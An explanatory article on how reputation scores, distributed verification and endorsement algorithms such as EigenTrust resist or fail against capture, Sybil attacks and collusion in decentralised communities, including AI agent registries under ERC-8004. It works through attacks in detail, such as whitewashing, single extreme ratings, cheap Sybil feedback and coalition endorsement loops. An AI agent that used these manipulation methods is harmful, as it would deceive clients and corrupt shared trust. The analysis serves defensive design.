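# How reputation and distributed verification resist capture in decentralised agent communities, and where they fail

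## What a decentralised agent community is, and how it can be captured, split or dominated

A decentralised agent community is a group of agents that trade, share resources or work together under common rules, with no manager who has authority over all of them. An agent is any participant that acts for itself or for an owner, such as a person, a trading program or an AI agent (a language model that can use tools to carry out tasks on its own). File-sharing networks, public blockchains and, in 2026, open registries where AI agents offer services to one another work this way. The volunteer editions of Wikipedia largely do too. Members decide among themselves whom to trust by rating one another, checking one another's work and voting on disputes.

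A firm that runs all its own agents has little need for reputation systems or distributed verification, because it can read the agents' logs, correct their behaviour and shut them down. The need arises when agents have different owners. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an emerging economy in which AI agents negotiate and buy on behalf of separate users and organisations, and in which no single party may be able to see the state of the whole system. One owner's agent cannot inspect the inner workings of another's, and neither owner has much reason to accept the other as supervisor. A central marketplace could supervise them all, but every member would then depend on the operator's honesty and its capacity to keep up. The paper allows for some central oversight alongside the market, and also calls for a reputation system strong enough that an agent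 gains more from long-term good standing than from any single deception.

### From one job to a say in the community

An imaginary community of 100 agents has a shared job market, where any member can post or take work, and a public record of every job, rating and verdict. Its members can expel an agent by majority vote. At the start, each agent has one vote and a different principal, the person or firm that controls it.

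An importer's agent posts a job to match 400 invoices to shipping records, and a bookkeeping agent takes it. The other members see the bookkeeper only as an identity, which is an account with a cryptographic key. Its whole work history belongs to that account, not to the owner behind it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with outsiders, warns that reputation depends on persistent identity, since an agent with a bad record can otherwise return under a new identity.

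The importer's agent alleges that 30 of the matches are wrong and gives the bookkeeper one point out of five. The bookkeeper had 20 earlier ratings with an average of 4.6, so if its reputation score is a plain average, the score drops to 4.43. Tomašev and colleagues sketch one way to keep such a history, in which the client signs a digital credential, the worker stores it, and a future client verifies the signature and believes the contents only if it trusts the signer. The signature proves who issued a rating but not that the rating is fair.

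Two other members check the bookkeeper's work by redoing 40 matches chosen at random. They find no errors, though they would have expected about three if 30 in 400 had been wrong. The importer's agent still objects, and the community draws five members by lot as a jury. The jury reads the record, sides with the bookkeeper and strikes out the bad rating. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (Lei and Lei, 2026) describes a platform with 22 AI agent seats, where any agent may challenge another's claim by putting up a stake, a deposit that a member can lose for cheating.

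The verdict affects more than one invoice job, because the bookkeeper's restored score will bring it clients, and in many designs a good score also brings authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) separates reputation, the public history of an agent's reliability, from trust, the private threshold that each client sets for a particular task. It proposes that high-reputation agents work with little supervision, while low-reputation agents face mandatory oversight and caps on transaction size. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the ERC-8004 registries for AI agents on three blockchains. These registries follow much the same path, from identity through feedback and validation to selection for the next task.

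A community may also use reputation scores to decide who can sit on juries or how much each member's ratings count. This creates a loop, because jurors are chosen by their scores and also correct the scores. While most members are honest, the loop gives more influence to those who do good work. But a group that gains a hold on the scores, the juries or the ratings can use it to gain a hold on the others.

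### Capture, fragmentation and concentration

Capture means that a coalition gains control of the process that scores, judges or expels members. The Croatian-language Wikipedia is a well-documented case. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) draws on 15 interviews with people who knew it or its sister editions. From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators ran the project, banned and blocked editors who objected, and slanted its articles towards far-right accounts of history. One interviewee recalled that a leading administrator had installed two friendly "checkusers", volunteers who can see the technical data that exposes fake accounts, and that one of them later fabricated such data.

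Fragmentation means that the community splits into groups that no longer share judgements, records or rules. This happened in 2020 to Steem, the blockchain behind a social network, whose token holders elect 20 "witnesses" to run it. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024), a survey of attacks on online organisations that decide by token vote, reports that the entrepreneur Justin Sun acquired 30% of the tokens, the witnesses froze them, and Sun won control after a struggle over the 20 seats. *Patterns for Blockchain Data Migration* records that users who objected made a fork, leaving with a copy of the chain that they continued under the name Hive.

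Concentration means that a small share of members holds most of the influence, even if nobody cheated. In late 2022, people left Twitter for Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers. *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023) found that the largest quarter of the servers held 96% of the users, and attributes the pressure to centralise to the users themselves.

In the 100-agent community, each of these failures can occur without the others. If clients keep choosing the same ten bookkeepers, so that those ten do 80% of the work while every member keeps one vote, work is concentrated but nobody has captured the community. If work is spread evenly but 51 members privately agree to vote as a bloc, they can capture the community by expelling the other 49 one at a time, even though every member started with an equal share of work and votes. If only 60 members usually vote, a bloc of 31 is enough.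 The community can also split without either concentration or capture. If fifty members adopt one rating rule and fifty adopt another, a good record in one half is worth nothing in the other, even when each half is fair and equal internally.

One kind of failure can lead to another. On Steem, the takeover caused the split. On Wikipedia, a split may have contributed to a capture. A review by the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, partly blamed the capture of the Croatian edition on the earlier decision to give national variants of a shared language their own editions. Kharazian and colleagues consider that explanation incomplete at best, because the Serbian and Bosnian editions had the same origin and were not captured. They put more weight on who could grant administrative rights. A founder of the Serbian edition described giving administrator rights to anyone who stayed for a month,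 and the right to appoint administrators to anyone who stayed for two. For a period, the Croatian edition had practically one active member who could appoint administrators. This comparison covers two communities and relies on participants' memories, so it makes the mechanism plausible but does not show how often it operates.

### One principal with many names, or many principals

In a Sybil attack, one principal poses as many independent identities to gain influence or escape punishment. A coalition is a group of agents that coordinate to manipulate the community's decisions in their favour. The two can look identical on the public record. For example, forty accounts that always praise one another could belong to one principal or to a coalition.

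*On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) uses notation to distinguish Sybils from coalitions. Let P be the set of principals, N the set of identities, and π the map from each identity in N to its owner in P. An identity i is a Sybil if some other identity j has the same owner, so that π(i) = π(j). A coalition consists of several different principals. A community without a central registrar can observe N but not π.

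*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) explains why it matters whether one principal can hold many accounts. Decentralised systems protect themselves through redundancy, giving the same task to several members and relying on the honest ones to outnumber the rest. This works only if those members are separate principals. If one principal holds 40 of the 100 accounts in the example community, a client who picks three checkers at random will draw at least two of them from that principal about 35% of the time. With one account, the same principal could fill at most one of the three places.

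Douceur proved that without a trusted authority to certify identities, a Sybil attack remains possible except under conditions that a large system is unlikely to meet, including that all participants have nearly equal resources and that every identity is tested at the same time. Letting members vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem. If the community admits anyone for whom q existing members vouch, then q dishonest members can admit as many invented identities (Sybils) as they like.

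Even so, Sybils and coalitions of real people call for different defences. Against Sybils, a community can make extra identities hard to create, or tie each identity to something a principal has only one of. Tomašev and colleagues discuss "proof of personhood", which uses a web of acquaintances or an iris scan to establish that an account belongs to a unique human. The members of a coalition of real people would pass any such test. On the Croatian Wikipedia, the coalition also controlled the office that detects fake accounts.

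Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024) note in *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* that colluding agents generally want different things and usually come from a fixed population, whereas Sybils are new participants, in any number, whose preferences match their creator's. A reward for informers may therefore break up a coalition, but it won't work on forty accounts controlled by one principal, because none of them has a separate interest in informing. If an expulsion requires more votes, a coalition has to find more recruits and give each of them a reason to join, while a Sybil attacker only has to open more accounts, which is easy unless accounts cost something.

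A remedy for one threat can also leave the other untouched or make it worse. Counting votes by token instead of by account defeats a Sybil attack, because a holder who spreads the same tokens over a thousand accounts gains no votes. Steem counted votes this way, which left it open to someone who could buy enough tokens.

### The Gini and Nakamoto coefficients

Researchers mostly describe concentration with two numbers. The Gini coefficient measures inequality across the whole community. To compute it, add up the differences between every pair of members and divide by the number of members times the total:

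G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (n × Σ xᵢ), where the upper sum runs once over each pair.

The result is 0 when all shares are equal and close to 1 when one member has everything. The Nakamoto coefficient, which Srinivasan and Lee, in *Quantifying Decentralization*, proposed in 2017, is the smallest number of holders who together control a decision, usually those with more than half of the total. Here are three ways in which ten members might share 100 points of influence:

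| Shares | Gini | Nakamoto |
|---|---|---|
| Ten members with 10 each | 0 | 6 |
| Five members with 19, five with 1 | 0.45 | 3 |
| One member with 55, nine with 5 | 0.45 | 1 |

Two communities can have the same Gini coefficient even when one is much easier to capture. In a community of five large and five small members, 25 pairs differ by 18 points each. In one with a single dominant member and nine equal smaller ones, nine pairs differ by 50 points each. The differences total 450 in both cases, and dividing by 10 × 100 (the number of members times the total points) gives a Gini coefficient of 0.45. But the dominant member can decide everything alone, while three of the five large members must agree to reach a decision. Srinivasan and Lee criticised the Gini coefficient for the same reason. They noted that a group of 1,000 exchanges with a coefficient of 0.8 might fall only after an attacker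 compromises 57 of them, while a group of ten miners with a coefficient of 0.7 might fall after just three are compromised.

A high Gini value is therefore weak evidence of domination. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) measured a Gini of 0.84 for posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, compared with 0.47 on Reddit. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found nearly the same value for Moltbook. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), which mapped who replied to whom each day, found that the most influential agents changed daily and no fixed group stayed on top. Posting a lot on Moltbook also doesn't give an agent the power to expel others. Concentration can also shift quickly. On the 22-seat platform, the four most active seats' share of activity scores fell from 97.2% to 49.4% in six days, though the top ten still held at least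 92%. The fall came around the time of two rule changes whose effects Lei and Lei could not separate (Lei Zhenbing created the platform).

The Nakamoto coefficient, the number of members who would have to collude to gain control, is more relevant to capture, but it has limits. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) objects that it presupposes a threshold at which somebody gains control and gives no information about anyone outside the top group. The coefficient also does not show whether members are already colluding, and its value depends on which part of the system one counts. Srinivasan and Lee advise computing it for every essential part and taking the lowest value. In the 100-agent community, the value for expulsions is 51. But if three members maintain the program that computes the scores, and any two of them can approve a change, the value for the whole community is 2.

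Both coefficients also depend on an accurate list of members. Dormant accounts raise the Gini coefficient. *SoK: Measuring Blockchain Decentralization* (Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of holdings of 3, 2 and 1, where adding a member with nothing raises the coefficient from 0.22 to 0.42. Sybils can raise or lower it. If the member with 55 points spreads them over five accounts of 11, the measured coefficient falls from 0.45 to 0.19. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two members hold 10 each and one splits their holding into accounts of 9 and 1. The measured coefficient rises from 0 to 0.30, although both members still hold 10.

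Yaish and colleagues proved that no inequality measure can be immune to Sybils, where one owner poses as several accounts, and also meet the usual requirement that moving wealth from a richer member to a poorer one reduces inequality. Someone who owns everything could split it evenly between two accounts or put 90% in one and 10% in the other. The usual requirement means the uneven split must rate as more unequal, but a measure immune to Sybils must rate both splits the same because the same person owns both accounts.

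Splitting an owner's holdings across several accounts can raise the Nakamoto coefficient or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it, because splitting makes the largest accounts smaller. In the example, the coefficient rises from 1 to 5. A low coefficient computed from accounts is therefore reliable evidence of concentration, but a high one is weak evidence of decentralisation unless someone has first worked out which accounts share an owner. Most of the blockchain studies that Ovezik and colleagues reviewed skipped that step.

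## Ratings when identities are cheap

Douceur showed that, without a trusted registrar, a member has only two ways to find out whether unfamiliar accounts share an owner. It can test them directly, or it can accept the word of accounts it has already admitted.

A direct test must be a task that two principals can do and one cannot. In one of Douceur's examples, each applicant receives a random number and must find two others which, when combined with it and run through a hash function (a calculation whose output looks random), give a result ending in a long row of zeros. Trial and error is the only method, so a solution is evidence that the applicant used computing time. But the deadline must allow the slowest honest member to finish, so an attacker with 50 times that member's computing power can solve 50 puzzles in time and present 50 identities. Everyone must also take the test at the same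 moment, because otherwise one machine can solve puzzles one after another and collect an unlimited number of identities. Storage tests avoid the timing problem, since a community can give each applicant a large file to keep and repeatedly ask for excerpts, but the file fills most of the applicant's storage and leaves little for useful work.

Vouching is also vulnerable when members test newcomers at different times. Suppose a community has 90 honest members and admits anyone for whom three of them vouch. An attacker with one weak machine can pass three members' tests under one name, then another three members' tests under a second name, and so on, ending up with 30 identities.

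Some networks without a registrar of their own rely on an outside one. Those that identify members by internet address depend on the organisations that allocate addresses, and Douceur warned that an unrelated change in the allocation could remove the protection this provides.

The proof shows only that extra identities remain possible. A community that cannot prevent them can still try to make them unprofitable.

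### Whitewashing and the distrust of newcomers

The simplest use for a new identity is whitewashing, which means dropping an account with a bad record and returning under another. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much this harms a community where accounts are free. In their model, members meet in random pairs each period. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point. If both cheat, neither gains anything. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. A fixed share of members, α, leaves after each period, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see what every account has done, but nobody can tell a newcomer from a veteran who has just changed accounts.

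If members could not change accounts, they could easily sustain cooperation by cooperating with everyone except accounts that broke this rule in the previous period. Nobody would gain by cheating. When accounts are free, a member can cheat, collect the extra point and return as a newcomer with whom everyone cooperates. Threatening to end all cooperation after any cheating would in theory deter everyone, but one malicious member or one mistake would then end cooperation for all, and in a large community somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

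What does work is to make newcomers pay dues. Veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it because they will soon be veterans. A member who cheats and changes accounts gains 1 point but has to pay the dues again. If a tenth of the members leave each period, the dues cancel the gain when veterans cheat newcomers in about 58% of their encounters. Each of these encounters produces 1 point in total (2 for the veteran, minus 1 for the newcomer), where cooperation would have produced 2. The average payoff per member and period therefore falls from 1 to

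1 − α/(2 − α)

which is about 0.95 when a tenth of the members leave each period and 0.86 when a quarter do. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community whose members sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better. As long as accounts stay free, cleverer rules of conduct cannot remove the cost of distrusting newcomers.

Dues are usually milder in practice. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who shipped at once to established buyers but waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear, and card traders who expected the person without a reputation to send first. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes limiting the size of transactions for low-reputation agents, which would work the same way.

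The model assumes that the public history is accurate. If a newcomer can forge a good record, it can skip the dues, and a good record is no longer evidence that its owner has anything to lose.

### Fees, stakes and proof of personhood

An entry fee turns the dues into a payment. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) gives an example in which participants divide a reward of 10 in proportion to the number of identities each presents. The other participants present three in total. If an identity costs 0.1, a player with one identity nets 2.4 and a player with two nets 3.8. Extending the example shows that the player does best with 14 identities, which net about 6.8. The fee would have to reach 1.5 to remove the gain from a second identity. An honest player would have to pay the same 1.5, which is 60% of the 2.5 that a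 single identity earns.

A uniform fee also hurts some members more than others. Friedman and Resnick consider a community where money matters a hundred times as much to poor members as to rich ones. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 point to a poor member and 0.01 to a rich one, cheating gains 1 point, and membership is worth about 10. A fee below $100 will not deter the rich member from cheating, but at $100 the poor member would give up 100 points to gain 10, and so will stay away. Sharing the fees among existing members returns the money to the community. However, it also gives people a reason to stay after they have lost interest, and those who expect to leave soon never recoup what they paid.

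A stake burdens honest newcomers less than a fee because they get it back. It deters an attacker only if someone is likely to detect cheating and can confiscate the stake. If cheating earns $5 per identity and the community catches one cheat in ten, the stake has to exceed $50 to make cheating unprofitable on average. Friedman and Resnick saw the need for a judge as the main drawback of stakes compared with fees. In a community without a manager, the judge would be a jury or a vote, and a coalition that captured it could confiscate honest members' stakes.

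Proof of personhood aims to make a person's first identity nearly free and the second very expensive. Friedman and Resnick proposed an early version, the "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and signs one certificate per person for each community. It signs without seeing the pseudonym on the certificate, much as someone might sign a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so it cannot later connect the pseudonym to the person. In their model, this restores full cooperation without excluding the poor. But the intermediary is the trusted authority that Douceur's result requires. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that someone must ensure each person gets only one certificate, usually through a manual or in-person check, which may be expensive or slow in a large system. The authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

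An attacker can still use other people's credentials. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to refuse to lend theirs, but an identity that is useful only for rating software agents may be easier to rent than one that opens a bank account. One person may also honestly run ten AI agents, so a personhood check has to limit the owner's total influence rather than the number of agents.

The following comparison uses invented amounts for an attacker who wants 40 accounts.

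| Barrier | Attacker's cost for 40 accounts | Honest newcomer's cost for one | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dues of ten badly paid jobs | 400 badly paid jobs | Ten badly paid jobs | Forge the record of the jobs |
| Fee of $5 | $200 | $5 | Pay it, if the attack earns more |
| Refundable stake of $50 | $2,000 tied up | $50 tied up | Avoid detection, or control the jury |
| Proof of personhood | 39 other people's credentials | One check and some privacy | Rent or steal credentials |

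### How false ratings move a score

Some false accounts will get past any of these barriers, and how much damage they do depends on how the community combines ratings. Take an agent with n ratings whose mean is m. If one more rating of value x arrives, the new mean is (nm + x)/(n + 1). Setting this equal to a target t and solving for x gives the single rating that moves the score to the target:

x = (n + 1)t − nm

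The bookkeeping agent in the 100-agent community had 20 ratings with a mean of 4.6. If the software accepts any number, a single rating of −50 lowers the mean to 2 (21 × 2 − 20 × 4.6 = −50). Adding honest ratings doesn't help much, because the attacker can enter a more extreme number. The breakdown point of a score is the smallest share of false inputs that can move it to any value. With n honest ratings, the breakdown point of an uncapped mean is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero as n grows.

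Capping the ratings changes this. If the highest permitted value is v, then k maximal ratings give a mean of (nm + kv)/(n + k), and reaching t takes

k = n(t − m)/(v − t)

Raising the mean of 20 ratings from 4 to 4.5, with ratings capped at 5, takes 20 × 0.5/0.5 = 20 false ratings. Raising it to 4.9 takes 180, because each false rating is only slightly above the target. The same calculation applies to lowering a score, with the minimum rating in place of the maximum, so bringing the bookkeeper from 4.6 to 3 on a scale that starts at 1 takes 16 one-point ratings. The number of false ratings an attacker needs now grows with the number of honest ones, which protects established agents but does little for an agent with two or three ratings.

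The median, the middle value of the sorted ratings, has a breakdown point of one half. With 20 honest ratings and 19 false ones, the median is still an honest rating, however extreme the false ones are, but a twentieth false rating gives the attacker control. Smaller shifts can take far fewer false ratings. If ten honest clients gave 4 and ten gave 5, the median is 4.5, and a single false 5 raises it to 5.

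The median also leaves out some things a client would want to know. If an agent satisfies six clients who each rate it 5 and defrauds four who each rate it 1, its median rating is 5 and its mean is 3.4. The one-half guarantee applies to ratings, not to the principals behind them, so a principal that can open unlimited accounts may easily supply a majority of the ratings.

### Four tests of the ERC-8004 registries

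The contracts implementing ERC-8004, the proposed standard for AI agent registries, have been live on Ethereum since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026), a design for authorising payments between agents. Xiong and colleagues collected the registration and feedback records on Ethereum and on two blockchains with lower fees, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the launch to 13 May 2026. They also collected the files those records link to, and data on payments of the type used by x402, a protocol that lets software pay small sums in digital dollars.

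| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback with no payment proof or task link | 95.4% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
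| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a trustworthy score. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale (commensurability). A minority of hostile ratings must not be able to move the score arbitrarily (robustness). Each rating must reflect a real interaction that others can verify (groundedness). Manipulation must cost more than it can earn (economic soundness). When they tested the plain mean of all feedback, it failed all four conditions.

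The scales are inconsistent because the standard lets reviewers put any number in the value field and attach any label. Reviewers have entered marks out of 100, marks out of 5, yes-or-no checks and revenue in dollars. On Base, 764 values exceed 100, and 730 of them are revenue figures. Even records with the same label use different scales, so sorting by label doesn't solve the problem. Of the 19 Ethereum records labelled "review", half have a value of 4 or less and a quarter have a value of 86 or more.

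Robustness fails because the contract computes an uncapped mean and accepts ratings as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its score to zero. Even if ratings had to lie between 0 and 100, one rating of 100 would lift the median agent past 90, the study's threshold for a trusted agent. Most agents have very short records, with an average of two ratings per rated agent on Ethereum and about four on Base.

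To test groundedness, the researchers searched the files attached to the feedback for proof of payment or a link to a task, and found almost none. Reviewers might have paid without attaching proof, so the researchers also checked the payment history of every reviewer on Base. Only 6.2% had ever sent a payment of the kind x402 uses, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the feedback. Some of the other feedback may still be honest, though a reader cannot tell it from invented feedback. A client can use a free service or pay in another way, and a monitoring program that reports whether an agent is reachable has no reason to buy anything.

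On Base, a false rating costs $0.0027 in transaction fees, while the median agent with identifiable income had received $0.70, or 259 times as much. The income figure leaves out payments that Xiong and colleagues could not assign to a single agent, so these agents may have earned more. But it measures past earnings, which an attacker does not automatically collect by improving a score. Xiong and colleagues did not study whether manipulation had caused anyone a loss, and a median income of $0.70 suggests that few clients had much to lose. The danger would grow if clients used the scores for larger purchases. *AgentValve* points out that a global score does not limit what a buyer can lose, so an agent that pays any seller with a score above 90 may risk an arbitrarily large amount on one false rating.

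### The shared-funder test

The contract's one rule against self-promotion is that an agent's registered owner or operator cannot rate it, but the owner can get round this by opening another account. To find such accounts, Xiong and colleagues traced where reviewers' funds came from. A new account on these blockchains normally needs a little of the chain's own currency to pay transaction fees, and somebody has to send it. For each reviewer, they identified the first account to send that currency, then the first account that funded the sender, and so on back to a root. They counted reviewers with the same root as one group, even if the reviewers work on different chains. They left out first funders that are smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), treating them as shared infrastructure.

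Honest strangers can share a funder too. Many people withdraw their first coins from an exchange, and exchanges commonly pay thousands of customers from the same ordinary account, which the exemption for smart contracts does not cover. A company may also fund several employees' accounts, and a platform may send starting money to everyone who signs up. Xiong and colleagues give no false-positive rate and describe no step to exclude exchange accounts. If 20 of 100 reviewers belong to one attacker, and 40 of the 80 honest reviewers got their first coins from the same exchange, the test flags 60 reviewers, close to the share on BNB Smart Chain, and is wrong about two thirds of them.

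The behaviour of some groups is stronger evidence. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all the feedback on the chain, and gave a score of 70 in 73% of them. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts. Each account gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction. The basic test would have missed this operator, who paid through a smart contract, and the researchers found it only by tracing those payments separately. The test can therefore err in both directions. Automated groups almost certainly wrote much of the feedback, but the exact share of Sybils remains uncertain.

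Removing the flagged feedback leaves most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base with no score at all. The percentages in the table above come from the study's abstract, while a table in its main text gives slightly different figures of 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%. Among the agents that kept some feedback, the flagged ratings had raised the typical score on Ethereum by 7 to 11 points and lowered it on BNB Smart Chain by 9 to 10. For Base, the study reports a drop of 9.0 points in one place and 0.2 in another, so the effect there is unclear. The lower scores on BNB Smart Chain suggest that not every flagged group was promoting its own agents. Some may have been automated rating services, though a service that rates from 20 accounts still has 20 times the influence of a reviewer with one.

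### The designers' defence

The designers never intended the plain mean to be the final judgement on an agent. In *ERC-8004*, the first draft of the standard, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) expected most scoring to happen outside the blockchain, in specialised services that would compete to interpret the public record. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, acknowledges that Sybils could inflate the reputation of fake agents, and relies on outside services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. The deployed contract computes a mean only after the caller supplies a list of reviewers to include.

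This is a fair answer to anyone who reads the registry as a finished reputation system, because a client that counts only five reviewers it knows is unaffected by ratings from ten thousand strangers. Some outside services filter the data. QuickNode (2026), whose website lets users browse the registries, computes its score only from values between 0 and 100 under approved labels. That filter removes the revenue figures and extreme values but lets through a false 100 from a new account.

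Xiong and colleagues reply that the services meant to rate the reviewers do not yet exist, and that any such service would have to start from the same unverified records. A client that doesn't know which sellers to trust is also unlikely to know which reviewers to trust. It could start from the few accounts it knows and follow their endorsements to others. Or it could rely on one popular scoring service, which would then hold much of the power the community had tried not to give a manager.

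Filtering by reviewer also reduces reviewers' privacy, because a reviewer reveals more about its own business as it builds a recognisable identity. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, notes that anyone can list all the feedback one account has given an agent and may infer trading patterns from it.

The drafts also contained safeguards that the deployed version lacks. The later draft limited scores to the range 0 to 100 and required an agent to sign an authorisation before a client could rate it. The limit would have prevented the attack with a single extreme value. The authorisation would have stopped strangers from sabotaging an agent they had never dealt with. But an owner could still have authorised its own Sybils, and an agent that expected a bad review could have refused to sign.

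### What the proposed repairs would leave open

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry assign each label a unit and a range, and that the contract reject values outside that range. They also recommend replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean (which drops the highest and lowest values) and limiting the weight of any single reviewer. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. These changes would stop an attacker from distorting an agent's score with one extreme rating or with repeated ratings from one account. An attacker could still open many accounts and give one plausible rating from each.

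They next recommend tying each rating to an interaction that others can verify, such as a completed payment. Verification is essential. The registry already lets reviewers attach a proof of payment, but nobody checks it, and 92.6% of the Base records that include one come from flagged reviewers, the same rate as for records without any evidence. If the proofs were checked, a saboteur would have to buy something from each victim. But an owner promoting its own agent would pay almost nothing, because it could send the agent $10 from a second account, post a rating of 100 and still have the $10, less the fees.

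Evidence from Amazon suggests that this would happen. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. The reviewers bought the product, posted five stars and typically received a refund. The products' average ratings rose briefly, but after the sellers stopped buying reviews, they fell and the share of one-star reviews grew. This market existed even though each fake review required a real customer and a real purchase, whereas a false rating on Base requires only a new account and a fraction of a cent. Most of the reviewers were separate people, so a test for shared ownership would not have caught them.

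To raise the cost, Xiong and colleagues suggest tying a reviewer's influence to money at risk. The registry could require reviewers to put up a stake, which they lose if someone successfully disputes their rating, or it could give more weight to reviewers who have paid more. Weighting by payments still favours the self-dealing owner, who can send the same $10 back and forth a hundred times and have it count as $1,000 of business, while an honest client with one small purchase has little say. A stake avoids this only if somebody notices the false rating, disputes it and gets a correct ruling.

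They also want the registry to limit influence per principal, by grouping reviewers who share a funder or by using verified identities. An agent's owner, and any account in the owner's funding group, could not rate the agent. This would catch careless attackers, and the rest would need separate sources of money. But if the registry treated all customers of one exchange as a single group, thousands of honest reviewers might together have no more influence than one. An attacker could then fund Sybils from the same exchange to use up the group's share. Verified identities would avoid this false grouping, but proving personhood costs money and reduces privacy.

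Better scoring would not stop whitewashing either. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal to link an agent's registrations on different blockchains to one main account, would keep a penalty on the main account even after the owner disconnects the registration that earned it. This would work only for owners who have linked their accounts, and an owner could still abandon the main account and open another. Since ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens, the owner could also buy an account with a good history to avoid being treated as a newcomer. On Base, a client who discarded all the flagged feedback would have no feedback left for 86.8% of the rated agents, and could not tell an honest agent among them from one that had just changed its identity.

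## Trust passed along chains of endorsement

An endorsement is a statement by one agent that it trusts another, and a client can follow endorsements outward from the few agents it already knows. If an importer trusts a bookkeeper and the bookkeeper endorses a translator, the importer has some reason to trust the translator too. A score built on this idea gives more weight to endorsements from trusted agents. A thousand new accounts endorsing one another should therefore gain nothing, but whether this works depends mainly on where the calculation starts.

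### How EigenTrust computes a score

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) described such a score for file-sharing networks, where attackers were answering almost any search with a decoy file.

Each agent i first counts its satisfactory downloads from agent j and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, which gives a local score sᵢⱼ. It then sets negative scores to zero and divides each score by the sum of its scores:

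cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σⱼ max(sᵢⱼ, 0)

Each agent's endorsements must add up to 1, so no agent can help a friend by giving it an enormous score. The drawback is that strangers and known cheats both get zero.

Next, the agent asks those it trusts about everyone else, and weights each answer by its trust in the source. If the importer gives the bookkeeper a trust score of 0.6 and a courier 0.4, and they give the translator 0.5 and 0.1, the importer's trust in the translator is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. Asking friends of friends repeats this step. If C is the table of all the cᵢⱼ and t is the list of scores, each round replaces t with Cᵀt, where Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns swapped. In a well-connected network, the scores settle on the same values whichever agent starts. These values form the principal eigenvector of Cᵀ, which gives the method its name. In a simulated network of 1,000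 members, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

Suppose a visitor moves from agent to agent, following endorsements at random in proportion to their weight. An agent's score is the share of time the visitor spends at that agent. A coalition can exploit this by endorsing only its own members, because a visitor who reaches the coalition never leaves.

EigenTrust counters this by sending the visitor back, with probability a at every step, to a short list of members whom the community trusts in advance. If p is the list of their weights, which add up to 1, the new scores are

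t′ = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

Suppose A and B are honest, while C and D form a coalition. A endorses only B. B gives 0.8 of its endorsement to A and 0.2 to C, which once did a job for B properly. C and D endorse only each other. With no pre-trusted members and a starting score of 0.25 each, the honest pair's combined score falls from 0.50 to 0.45 after one round, 0.40 after two and about 0.05 after twenty. In the end, C and D hold everything, although only a fifth of one honest agent's endorsement ever reached them. If A is the one pre-trusted member, the final scores depend on a as follows:

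| Pre-trusted share a | A | B | C | D | Coalition's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 6% |

The coalition still gains from its loop. When *a* is 0.2, C would score only 0.07 if it endorsed A instead of D, and D would score 0. A larger *a* reduces this gain, but it also makes the scores depend more on the list and less on anyone's conduct.

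### What the simulations found

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on a simulated network with 63 honest members, three of them pre-trusted. When a coalition made up 40% of the network and shared only decoys, about 87% of downloads were decoys if members chose sources at random, and about 10% if they used EigenTrust. Honest members' mistakes accounted for much of that 10%. Without pre-trusted members, forming a coalition raised the attackers' scores sharply.

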